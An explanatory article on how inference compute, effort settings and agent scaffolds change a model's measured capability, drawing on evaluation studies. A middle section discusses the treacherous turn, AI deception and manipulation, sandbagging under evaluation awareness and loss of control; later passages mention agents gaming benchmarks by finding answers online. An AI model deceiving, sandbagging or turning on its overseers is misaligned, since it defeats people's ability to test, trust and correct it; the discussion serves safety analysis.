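# How reasoning compute and agent scaffolds change the capability of a single AI model

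## Background: one model, many levels of capability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over a hundred experts, defines the capabilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) system as the tasks it can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions" (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). A language model's capability depends heavily on those conditions, although people usually speak of it as a fixed property. The same trained model, with no internal changes, may fail a task when it has to answer immediately, solve it when it can reason for some minutes first, and solve much harder tasks when it has a computer to work on.

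### One bug, one model, three runs

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful text. After training, the weights stay fixed. Running the trained model is called inference. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text about as long as a short word. It writes one token at a time, and each one takes a full pass through the network. Inference compute, the computation used to run the model, therefore grows with the number of tokens.

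Suppose a programmer has a billing program that sometimes charges a customer twice, and pastes the code into a chat with a model.

The model can answer at once, writing perhaps two hundred tokens that name a likely cause, with no further computation. The answer may well be right if the fault is of a familiar kind, but if the fault lies in how two distant parts of the program interact, the model has to diagnose it without writing down any intermediate steps.

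The same model can also reason before it answers, writing a chain of thought in which it splits the problem into steps, tries out explanations and drops those that fail. Bengio and colleagues give an example adapted from real responses. A riddle describes something "dark as night in the morning light" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and forces its reading of every line to fit. A reasoning system considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. According to OpenAI's developer guide, such reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Users pay for these tokens but do not see them.

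Developers now offer a reasoning effort setting, with levels such as low, high and max, that controls how much a model reasons and acts before it finishes. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models, *Effort*, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at higher effort. A token budget is a hard limit on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. A model at low effort wraps up early and gives its answer, while a model that reaches a hard limit stops even if it has not finished. OpenAI warns that this can happen before any visible answer appears.

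Effort settings have two limitations as a way to measure how reasoning affects capability. First, the levels are not comparable across models. According to Anthropic, a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5. Second, some models do not let users turn reasoning off. Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set the effort to "none", so neither can be tested without reasoning, at least through the ordinary controls.

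Finally, the same model can work as an agent. The programmer gives it a command line, a text window for running programs, and software that carries out its commands and returns the results. The model opens the files, writes a test that reproduces the double charge, runs it, reads the error, edits the code and runs the test again, possibly for hours. The surrounding software is called the scaffold. It gives a model tools, memory, repeated steps and sometimes other model instances. For example, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) describes a feature Google is previewing in which a team of agents divides up a project and its members check one another's work.

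A scaffold can let a model run a program to check whether its fix works, which longer reasoning alone cannot do. Reasoning effort also affects how a model uses its scaffold. Lowering the effort setting on a Claude model reduces its reasoning and also makes its tool calls fewer and terser.

For most of the past decade, AI models became more capable largely because training runs got bigger. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, which popularised models trained to reason at length (Raschka, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*), and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 about four months later. Inference compute has since become a main source of performance, a shift Toby Ord described early on in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The current frontier models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Franzen dates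 Carbon's general release to 10 November 2026, four weeks after Google opened up its previous frontier model, which Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

### Why the level matters

Some harms only become possible above a certain level of ability. The gravest is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. It would require capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Scaffolds make it hard to separate the model's capabilities from the opportunities its deployment provides, because a tool such as a command line with internet access increases both.

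A model's level of capability also matters for misuse by people. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Such decisions depend on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which typically set out the measures a company will take when its models reach predefined thresholds.

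To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers have to get it to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. Elicitation involves every setting in the billing example: how the task is worded, how much the model may reason, how many tokens it may use, and which tools it has. Anthropic recommends keeping the max setting mainly for measuring a model's ceiling. A tester who only lets the model answer immediately learns very little about what the agent could do. Elicitation can also fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and then performs below its real ability.

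Passing such a test proves that the model has the ability under those conditions, but a model that fails might still pass with a different combination of prompt, effort, budget and scaffold.

### The treacherous turn

Even perfect elicitation of a model's abilities would not show how it will behave once it is stronger. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the best-known reason for doubt. Bostrom imagines years in which smarter machines keep turning out to be safer. Self-driving cars crash less as they improve, and military robots cause less collateral damage. Researchers then test a promising general AI in an isolated sandbox, and its behaviour becomes more reassuring as its intelligence increases. They release it, with catastrophic results. Bostrom calls this pattern the treacherous turn. While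 an AI is weak, it cooperates, and does so better as it gets smarter, but it stops without warning once it is strong enough to win.

The argument applies to a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Such an AI needs only a goal and a fair estimate of the odds, not malice. *Treacherous Turn*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two incentives. An agent gets more from trade and cooperation than from force until it reaches some level of strength. It also has a reason to look friendly for as long as its operators can shut it down or alter it.

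Bostrom also describes a version in which the AI does no early plotting. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it succeeds by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably. This version is harder for testers because, until the AI has this idea, there is no hidden plan to uncover and it passes every test honestly.

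Others expect roughly the opposite. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, since lies soon get complicated to maintain. This argument led to the "sordid stumble" thesis, which holds that an AI without decent values will give itself away before it learns to deceive well. On this view, its first lies will be clumsy enough that people will catch them and warn others.

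Stuart Armstrong and a co-author reject the stumble with a thought experiment about a newsfeed. A company trains a system to show people stories that they will label "unbiased". Because the training rewards the label, the system learns from its first day to appear fair. It may discover that one blatantly slanted story makes the twenty around it look balanced, and then work out which slant suits which kind of reader. The system never begins to lie, clumsily or otherwise, because it has been manipulating people all along.

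The example shows that manipulation can start in systems far too simple to have anything like a plan. It shows less about whether anyone would notice. An engineer could detect the newsfeed system's bias by measuring it directly instead of counting labels. A commenter on the post proposes a similar check, in which the AI is put in a toy world of simulated people whom it could manipulate in ways its developers can detect. This would expose a system too simple to suspect a test.

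### The deceptive-but-weak phase

The stumble thesis implies a deceptive-but-weak phase, in which an AI would deceive people but could not yet avoid being caught. If this phase exists, it would be extremely useful to safety research, because it would provide real examples of misalignment while people can still respond. *Continuity Assumptions*, a forum post, argues that the phase follows from smooth progress. If capability rises without jumps, there must be intermediate systems, including "Proto-deceptive systems which are bad at deception", and their existence eases the worry that alignment has to succeed on the first try.

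The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger doubted that any such warning would come. In the discussion of the post *Homogeneity vs Heterogeneity in AI Takeoff Scenarios*, a critic replied that a lack of warning would require a jump from AI systems that can barely deceive anyone to systems that can carry out a treacherous turn together. The critic saw no reason to expect such a jump but agreed with Hubinger that it would mean fewer warnings, so the size of the steps in capability is important.

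Capability can rise in large steps even when the underlying progress is smooth, because people encounter that progress through model generations, each a newly trained model that replaces an earlier one from the same developer. If the deceptive-but-weak phase covers a stretch of width *w* on a single capability scale, and successive generations are a distance *s* apart, then at least one generation must land in the phase when *s* is no larger than *w*. If *s* is larger, and the phase could lie anywhere relative to the release schedule, the chance that a generation lands in it is *w*/*s*. For example, when *s* is twice *w*, developers miss the phase half the time, going from a generation too weak to try deception to one good enough to get away with it.

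Capability includes at least three separate abilities: deceiving people, overpowering them, and judging whether one could do either. A system that lies poorly but judges its own weakness well might behave well and wait, so people would see no failed attempts, however small the steps in capability. A system with uneven abilities might overrate itself and fail visibly when it is already quite dangerous. Smooth progress makes a visible phase of failed attempts more likely but does not guarantee it.

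### Turning the settings down, and up

The way a model is run bears on the missing levels from two directions.

A strong model run with less reasoning or fewer tools might serve as a stand-in for a weaker one. If stand-ins behave like the weaker models they replace, researchers can create as many intermediate systems as they like between two generations, which in the terms above shrinks *s*, and deliberately look for the deceptive-but-weak phase. But a stand-in may not be faithful, because it keeps the strong model's weights and therefore everything the model learned in training, possibly including when to behave well. It could match a weaker model's score and still fail on different tasks, for different reasons.

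The other question is whether people can reach untested levels of capability by turning up the settings after testing. A post-release gain is an increase in a released model's capability that comes from how people run it, not from new training by its developer. For example, a user may allow the model ten times as many tokens, or someone may write a better scaffold. If such gains are large enough, a model that tested below a capability threshold could exceed it without any change to its weights. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because their developers cannot recall them.

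Both questions depend on the shape of the capability curve, which plots a model's success rate against the inference compute it may use. Stand-ins come from the low end of the curve, and post-release gains come from the high end. The size of those gains depends on whether testing stopped on the slope, where more compute still raises the success rate, or on the plateau, where it adds little.

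## How more inference compute raises a model's success rate

Extra inference compute gives a model more chances to reach a correct answer, either in series or in parallel. In serial scaling, later work builds on earlier work, as when a model reasons for longer or fixes its own code after a failed test. In parallel scaling, the model attempts the same task several times from scratch, and a person or program chooses among the results. The same number of tokens can produce very different success rates depending on how a tester divides them.

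### Longer reasoning in one call

A call is a single request to the model, which responds with one stretch of reasoning and output. Within a call, each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model can build on its earlier steps or correct them.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, a crude but effective way to control the length of this reasoning. They trained an open-weight model on 1,000 worked solutions, after which it reasoned at length and wrote a special marker when it finished. To shorten the reasoning, their software inserts the marker at a chosen limit, and the model has to give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and writes "Wait" instead. In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and is about to stop. After "Wait", it goes back to the question, spells the word out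 again and gets three.

Forcing the model to keep reasoning raised its score on the thirty problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. The score flattened after about six rounds of "Wait", and blocking the model's stop marker too often could send it into repetitive loops. Pushing this model past its stopping point therefore helped only a little, although it was a small model by today's standards.

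Budget forcing gives exact control over reasoning length, unlike an effort setting, but it requires access to the model's raw token stream. Customers of closed models generally lack that access.

### Longer runs

An agent calls the model many times in a row, and each call processes the history of the run again. A hundred calls with 100,000 tokens of history each therefore process about ten million tokens, although the agent may have written only a small share of them. This is why token budgets for agents run into the millions.

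A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used context compaction to continue runs past this limit. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier steps. A summary loses detail, but without one the run would have had to end when the window filled up, at 200,000 tokens for the smallest window. The study set reasoning effort to high throughout and capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call, so the extra millions of tokens went into more steps rather than longer reasoning per call.

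At the most basic level, a larger budget helps by letting the agent finish its run. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent building circuit simulations passed 1 of 48 runs under a limit of 115,000 output tokens, because it used up its budget before writing anything. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62. It also passed all 4 runs in a small control batch where the instructions still stated the old limit but the software enforced the new one, so the enforced limit had held it back.

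AISI and the security company Irregular expect that, past some point, extra steps add little to a model's success rate because they mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path, or met a problem that it cannot solve with any amount of compute.

### Repeated attempts

A model can also try a task more than once. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

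1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If every task is equally hard for a model and it has a 5% chance of solving each one per attempt, its success rate over 25 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^25, or 72%. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest also averages 5% per attempt, but its success rate is still 5% after 25 attempts. How much a model gains from more attempts therefore cannot be predicted from its average single-attempt score alone.

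In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tested models on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that testers tried to trick them into answering. On each item, the failure rate shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, *k*. The average over all items improved much more slowly, because a minority had tiny chances of success and kept failing long after the others had succeeded. With many attempts, the average failure rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k*^*b*, where the exponent *b* depends on how many items have a chance of success close to zero.

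In *FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on software agents, the base model solved 27.9% of tasks in one attempt and 61.1% when allowed up to eleven, with the benchmark's tests checking each attempt. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved 97% within eleven attempts. Differences in difficulty alone could easily explain the shortfall, though some of it may have arisen because the attempts were not fully independent.

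All of these figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That is fair when a program can check the answers, as with code that has to pass tests. Elsewhere, someone still has to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, set out the usual methods:

- A checker discards every candidate that fails a test. If the test is incomplete, more candidates mean more wrong answers that pass it.
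- A vote picks the most common answer. In the 5% example, it would pick the right answer only if the model's errors were so scattered that no wrong answer came up more often.
- A second model scores the candidates, and the highest score wins. This is called best-of-N. With enough candidates, the winner may be one that exploits a flaw in the scoring, so accuracy can fall as N grows.

Hariri and colleagues also describe search methods, which score unfinished lines of reasoning and drop the weak ones early. These methods save tokens, but they depend on a scorer that can evaluate incomplete reasoning.

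### The capability curve

McFadyen and colleagues define the curve from individual runs. Let *s*ᵢ be the score that run *i* finally earns (1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure, on most benchmarks), and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The curve for one run is a single step:

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if κᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

The capability curve is the mean over all *N* runs:

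*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*ᵢ(*t*)

Suppose three of four runs solve a task, after 1 million, 3 million and 20 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The success rate is 25% with a budget of 1 million tokens per run, 50% with 3 million and 75% with 20 million. A tester who stops every run at 10 million tokens would report 50%.

To estimate whether a curve was still rising when testing stopped, McFadyen and colleagues compare its height *y* at the cap, the largest budget allowed, with its height at half the cap:

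*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here *g* is the growth in success rate, in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If success rises from 57% to 60% over the last doubling, *g* is 3/log₁₀ 2, or about 10 points. They treat anything below 1 point as weak remaining growth. However, *g* only measures growth up to the token cap. In the four-run example with a cap of 10 million, the success rate doesn't change between 5 and 10 million tokens, so *g* is zero, even though another run would have succeeded at 20 million.

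These curves can never fall, because a run keeps credit for the best answer it submitted. McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the runs in which models got no feedback, counting only the first or the last submission. Success rates dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, because models that found a correct fix kept it. Part of a capability curve's height therefore depends on having a way to tell which answer is right. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

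Success rates often grow roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. The attempts in FC-SWE follow this pattern fairly well. Success rose from 27.9% with one attempt to 36.3% with two, 48.1% with four and 58.0% with eight. The distribution of tokens needed across runs may explain the pattern. *S*(*t*) is the share of runs that need no more than *t* tokens. If as many runs need between 1 and 10 million tokens as need between 10 and 100 million, then each tenfold increase adds an equal share, and the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar line from a model of reasoning as a random walk over a network of skills.

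If each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same amount to the success rate, the gain per token falls steeply, because each step takes ten times as many tokens as the one before. The success rate also can't keep rising at that pace forever, because it cannot exceed 100%. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tracks how agents improve while they work on a task, fits their progress against the logarithm of time with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then almost in a straight line, and then levels off. A test that covers only the middle stretch cannot show where progress will level off. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the researcher Noam Brown proposed evaluating models with whole curves of this kind, because single scores don't show trends that matter for safety.

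### How much larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues tested twelve models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI each attempted the same five benchmarks under two conditions, with five runs per task in each condition. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition, it learned after each submission whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended once it fully succeeded. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. In both conditions, the researchers invited the model to refine its answer or try something quite different. They also included earlier results from two sets of hacking tasks, which had budgets of up to 50 and 100 million tokens and gave feedback on success.

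The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond the usual published limit. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | about 12 |
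| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | about 0.1 |

The two large gains are uncertain. They varied between models by nearly as much as the average gains, and the FrontierMath set had only twelve tasks, so each task accounts for more than eight percentage points of the score.

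The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading for a different reason. The token budget rose only from 7.3 to 10 million, and per tenfold increase in tokens, success rates rise almost as much as on FrontierMath. All six models were still improving at the cap. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median task allows 15 minutes. Most published TerminalBench results therefore come from runs that used far fewer tokens.

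AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research programme, gives a much larger figure of about 25% for software tasks. It measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, rather than starting at the usual upper limits. Both figures can be correct because the gain depends on how much compute the comparison starts from.

### Why the gains differ

One reason is that some benchmarks already had large token budgets. SWE-Bench Pro runs could use about 16 million tokens, and by that point this kind of scaling had produced most of the gains it could.

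That does not explain HealthBench, where every model plateaued within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. A model that writes code can run it, and a model that attacks a computer system can see whether it got in. A model that answers a patient's question has no such test, so more reasoning does little to show which answer is better. The results on the hacking tasks fit this explanation. On the shorter tasks, which ask an agent to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

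Outside feedback can substitute for this kind of checking. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools, repeated submission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16 and 13. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically clear difference to eventual success. The Humanity's Last Exam result is the least realistic, because someone with an open research question rarely has a judge who already knows the answer. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions so that models could not succeed by trying every option, but a model told that its answer is wrong can still eliminate guesses one by one.

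Some of the plateaus occurred because models began repeating their answers before they had used all their tokens. A safeguard ended a run when the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. When models received no feedback, this safeguard stopped 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and all runs on HealthBench. Most runs never reached 30 million tokens, so a flat curve out to that point does not show that using the full budget would be useless. A scaffold that pushed the model towards new approaches might have used the remaining tokens better. McFadyen and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound because they used one simple scaffold throughout.

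### One long run or several short ones

To compare serial and parallel scaling, McFadyen and colleagues took a fixed total of tokens and either gave it all to one run or split it among ten. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the average success rate by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench, but by only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench. The newest models generally gained the least.

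Splitting a token budget across several runs helps only once each run is long enough to make progress. Ten short runs began to outperform one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, the total had to reach at least 5 million tokens. In those tasks an agent has to explore files, run programs and correct its mistakes, and ten agents that each stop a tenth of the way through may all fail.

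The 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably too large, because a task counts as passed if any one of ten runs passes, which favors runs that the grader scored too high. The grader was a small language model, and its scores scattered around those of two stronger graders with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues found as many errors upward as downward and argue that they cancel out, but that applies to average scores. Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem, since its grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers in a check.

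The choice between a longer chain of thought and parallel runs also depends on waiting time. A model generates a chain of thought one token after another, while parallel runs can all happen at once. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe parallel methods as faster but less efficient with compute. That holds for small budgets, but parallel methods can be more efficient at very large ones.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied this reversal in *When Agents Slow Down*. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program. These problems have no final right answer, and every intermediate solution gets a score. Liu and colleagues converted the scores into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss.

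The gain from parallel sampling on this scale can be calculated exactly. Suppose one side draws *n* independent solutions and the other draws *m* from the same source. The best of all *n* + *m* solutions is equally likely to be any of them, so the odds that the first side holds it are *n* to *m*. Ten times as many attempts give odds of ten to one, or 400 points, whatever the task. Agents in a single long session initially gained faster than this, because they could build on their earlier work. But their gains shrank, and by the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly than independent attempts would have. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and then uses its tokens to refine it.

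If so, the best plan is to run each session until its advantage fades and then start another. On one packing puzzle, three sessions of about 33 million tokens beat a single session of 100 million by 264 points, winning about 82% of comparisons. They beat ten sessions of 10 million by 355 points. Liu and colleagues present the number three as a prediction from the measured curve, but their formula rounds down and would give two. The direct comparison of six ways to split the budget is better evidence, though it covers one model on one puzzle, with a similar result on a second benchmark.

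The strongest human contestants in programming competitions lasting 10 to 14 days showed the opposite pattern, gaining more from each later doubling of time. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, likewise draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's for most current tasks, but notes that this could change.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

How many tokens an agent needs depends strongly on how long the task would take a person. AISI took 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks and found the cheapest successful run by any model on each. The tokens needed grew as a power of the time a skilled human would take:

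tokens = *c* × (human time)^*b*

Here *c* is a constant and *b* was between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. An agent therefore uses five to ten times as many tokens on a task that takes a person ten times as long. Because the relation holds even for the runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI attributes it to the work a task requires and not just to agents wasting tokens.

A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Suppose an hour-long task takes at least a million tokens and *b* is 1. Under a limit of 2.5 million, any task longer than two and a half hours will count as a failure, however capable the model is. About 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with less than 30 million. For the same reason, estimates of a model's time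 horizon (the length of task it can complete at a given success rate) rise with the budget.

The relation is rough, because individual tasks scatter widely around it and the data include only tasks that some model solved. AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These token counts rise faster than the fitted exponent allows, since an hour is only sixty times as long as a minute, so they are loose orders of magnitude at best.

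*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) provides some independent support from mathematics. It compared models with the fastest human solvers on Project Euler's programming and mathematics puzzles, and tested whether token use grows faster than human solving time, which would give an exponent above 1. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at very high effort, the exponent was 0.644, meaning tokens grew more slowly than human time, and human time accounted for about half of the variation. Only five of the paper's fits gave exponents above 1, all of them for agents. The GPT-5.4 fit excluded puzzles that the model solved less than half the time, so it describes token use on puzzles within the model's ability, not how far that ability extends.

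AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets to distinguish a weak model from one given too little compute. This involves raising the budget until the model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve repeatedly, stops growing. For the hardest tasks, this requires the high-budget runs that a fixed budget was meant to avoid. AISI lists predicting high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open problem.

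## What tools and agent scaffolds add

An agent can use millions of tokens only if a scaffold keeps calling the model. The scaffold also changes what the model can achieve with each token.

### The parts of a scaffold

A bare language model takes in one piece of text and returns another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, say this suits some tasks badly, including those with many subtasks, those that need trial and error, and those so long that the model has to store information and retrieve it later.

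The central part of a scaffold is the act-and-observe loop, which runs the model's commands and returns the results. The loop lets a model test and correct a program that a bare model would have to get right without running it. ReAct, the standard simple scaffold, consists of little more than this loop.

Tools make up for gaps in a model's knowledge and precision. Toolformer, a 2023 model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on arithmetic, facts and dates, though the translator brought no significant gain. Tools can also enable specification gaming, which is scoring well on a task by means its author did not intend. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports eight cases in which agents with web access found a benchmark's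 answers online.

Memory compensates for the limited context window. One form is context compaction, which replaces old steps with a summary. Another is a store that the agent can search or reuse. The Minecraft agent Voyager, for example, builds a library of working code in which complex skills call simpler ones. Memory does not always help. In a simulation of football management, *FromPitch2Board* (2026) compared one scaffold with and without memory of earlier sessions. One of the two scores hardly changed, and the other was about one and a half standard errors lower with memory.

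An agent with tools can check whether its answer works, which a bare model cannot do. Kapoor and colleagues examined agent logs and found that agents that took explicit steps to verify a result, such as writing a test, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Some of that difference is probably a selection effect, because an agent already close to a solution has more to verify.

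A scaffold can divide work among several instances of the model, so that one bad idea does not determine the whole run. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes Triframe, in which one instance gives strategic advice before every action, several others propose actions, and another group rates them. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a main instance in a simple loop, and that instance can start others to search files or plan.

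There is little evidence that this division helps. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involve rerunning a published study's code to reproduce a result. They let GPT-5.4 run up to one, three, six or nine extra instances at once in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It solved 95%, 97%, 92% and 97% of the tasks, respectively. These scores differ by only one or two tasks, but they were already so high that there was little room for improvement.

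### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit for improvements as different as a calculator and a tree search. They chose training compute, because more of it reliably makes models better at most things. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance by the same amount. In principle, the method has four steps:

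1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach *p*\*.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, which rarely allowed an exact estimate and often gave only a lower bound. For example, GPT-3 took about twenty times as much compute to train as Toolformer, so on the benchmarks where Toolformer did better, its tools helped at least as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

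Elsewhere they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds *a* points, and the enhancement adds *d* points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(*d*/*a*)

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that tries several actions at each step, scores them and explores the promising ones further. On a set of questions, it beat the ReAct scaffold by 39 points. GPT-4, which used perhaps ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points. At that rate, a 39-point gain would take 10^(39/15), or about 400, times more training compute. This estimate is extremely sensitive to the gap between the two models, and a 20-point gap would have given about 90. Davidson and colleagues call their figure very uncertain.

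"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys enhancements applied after a model's initial training, such as tool use and scaffolding. Most of them improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Any extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Some enhancements didn't increase the compute needed to run the model, while others increased it a hundredfold or more.

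The survey includes methods that change the model's weights, such as training Toolformer to use tools. Other methods leave the weights unchanged. Among these, putting worked examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than 26x on one benchmark, and having the model write out its reasoning steps gave more than 9x on several. LATS gave a gain of more than 10x on programming problems but cost about eighty times as much to run.

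This unit works poorly for agents. If no bare model of any size can do a task, then *C*′ does not exist. If extra training hardly helps on a benchmark, a small improvement from a scaffold translates into a very large factor. The estimates also go out of date quickly. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for written reasoning with data from newer models, the gains were smaller.

Newer work has mostly measured scaffolds by price and accuracy instead. In a 2026 forum post, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the public results of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in more than one scaffold. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one made for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold per year, so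 such a switch would be equivalent to about two years of progress.

That figure depends on the general-purpose scaffold Gundlach and colleagues used as a baseline, and a specialised scaffold may be fitted too closely to its benchmark. They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after controlling for price and benchmark. But stronger models usually cost more, so controlling for price removes part of the difference between models. They couldn't tell which parts of a scaffold mattered, because the scaffolds on the leaderboard differ in many ways at once.

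### Inference, systems and asset gain

Tools and scaffolds are only one way to get more out of an existing model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three sources of "non-model gains".

**Inference gain** comes from using more computation when the model runs. One example is DeepSeek-V3.2, which outscored the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

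**Systems gain** comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of agents. It also includes additional training for a narrow use, so it is broader than scaffolding. One example is Big Sleep, a Google system that connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent based on a language model to find a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers.

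**Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers don't have. For example, a government might connect a model to specialised hardware or to classified data on undisclosed software flaws or enhanced pathogens.

The effects of tools and inference compute are hard to separate in practice, and Goemans and colleagues say that many breakthroughs combine the two. A security agent needs tools to recognise a flaw and a lot of inference compute to scan enough code. Big Sleep shows that a system can do something new, but we can't tell how much its particular design contributed without running the same model in a plain loop for comparison.

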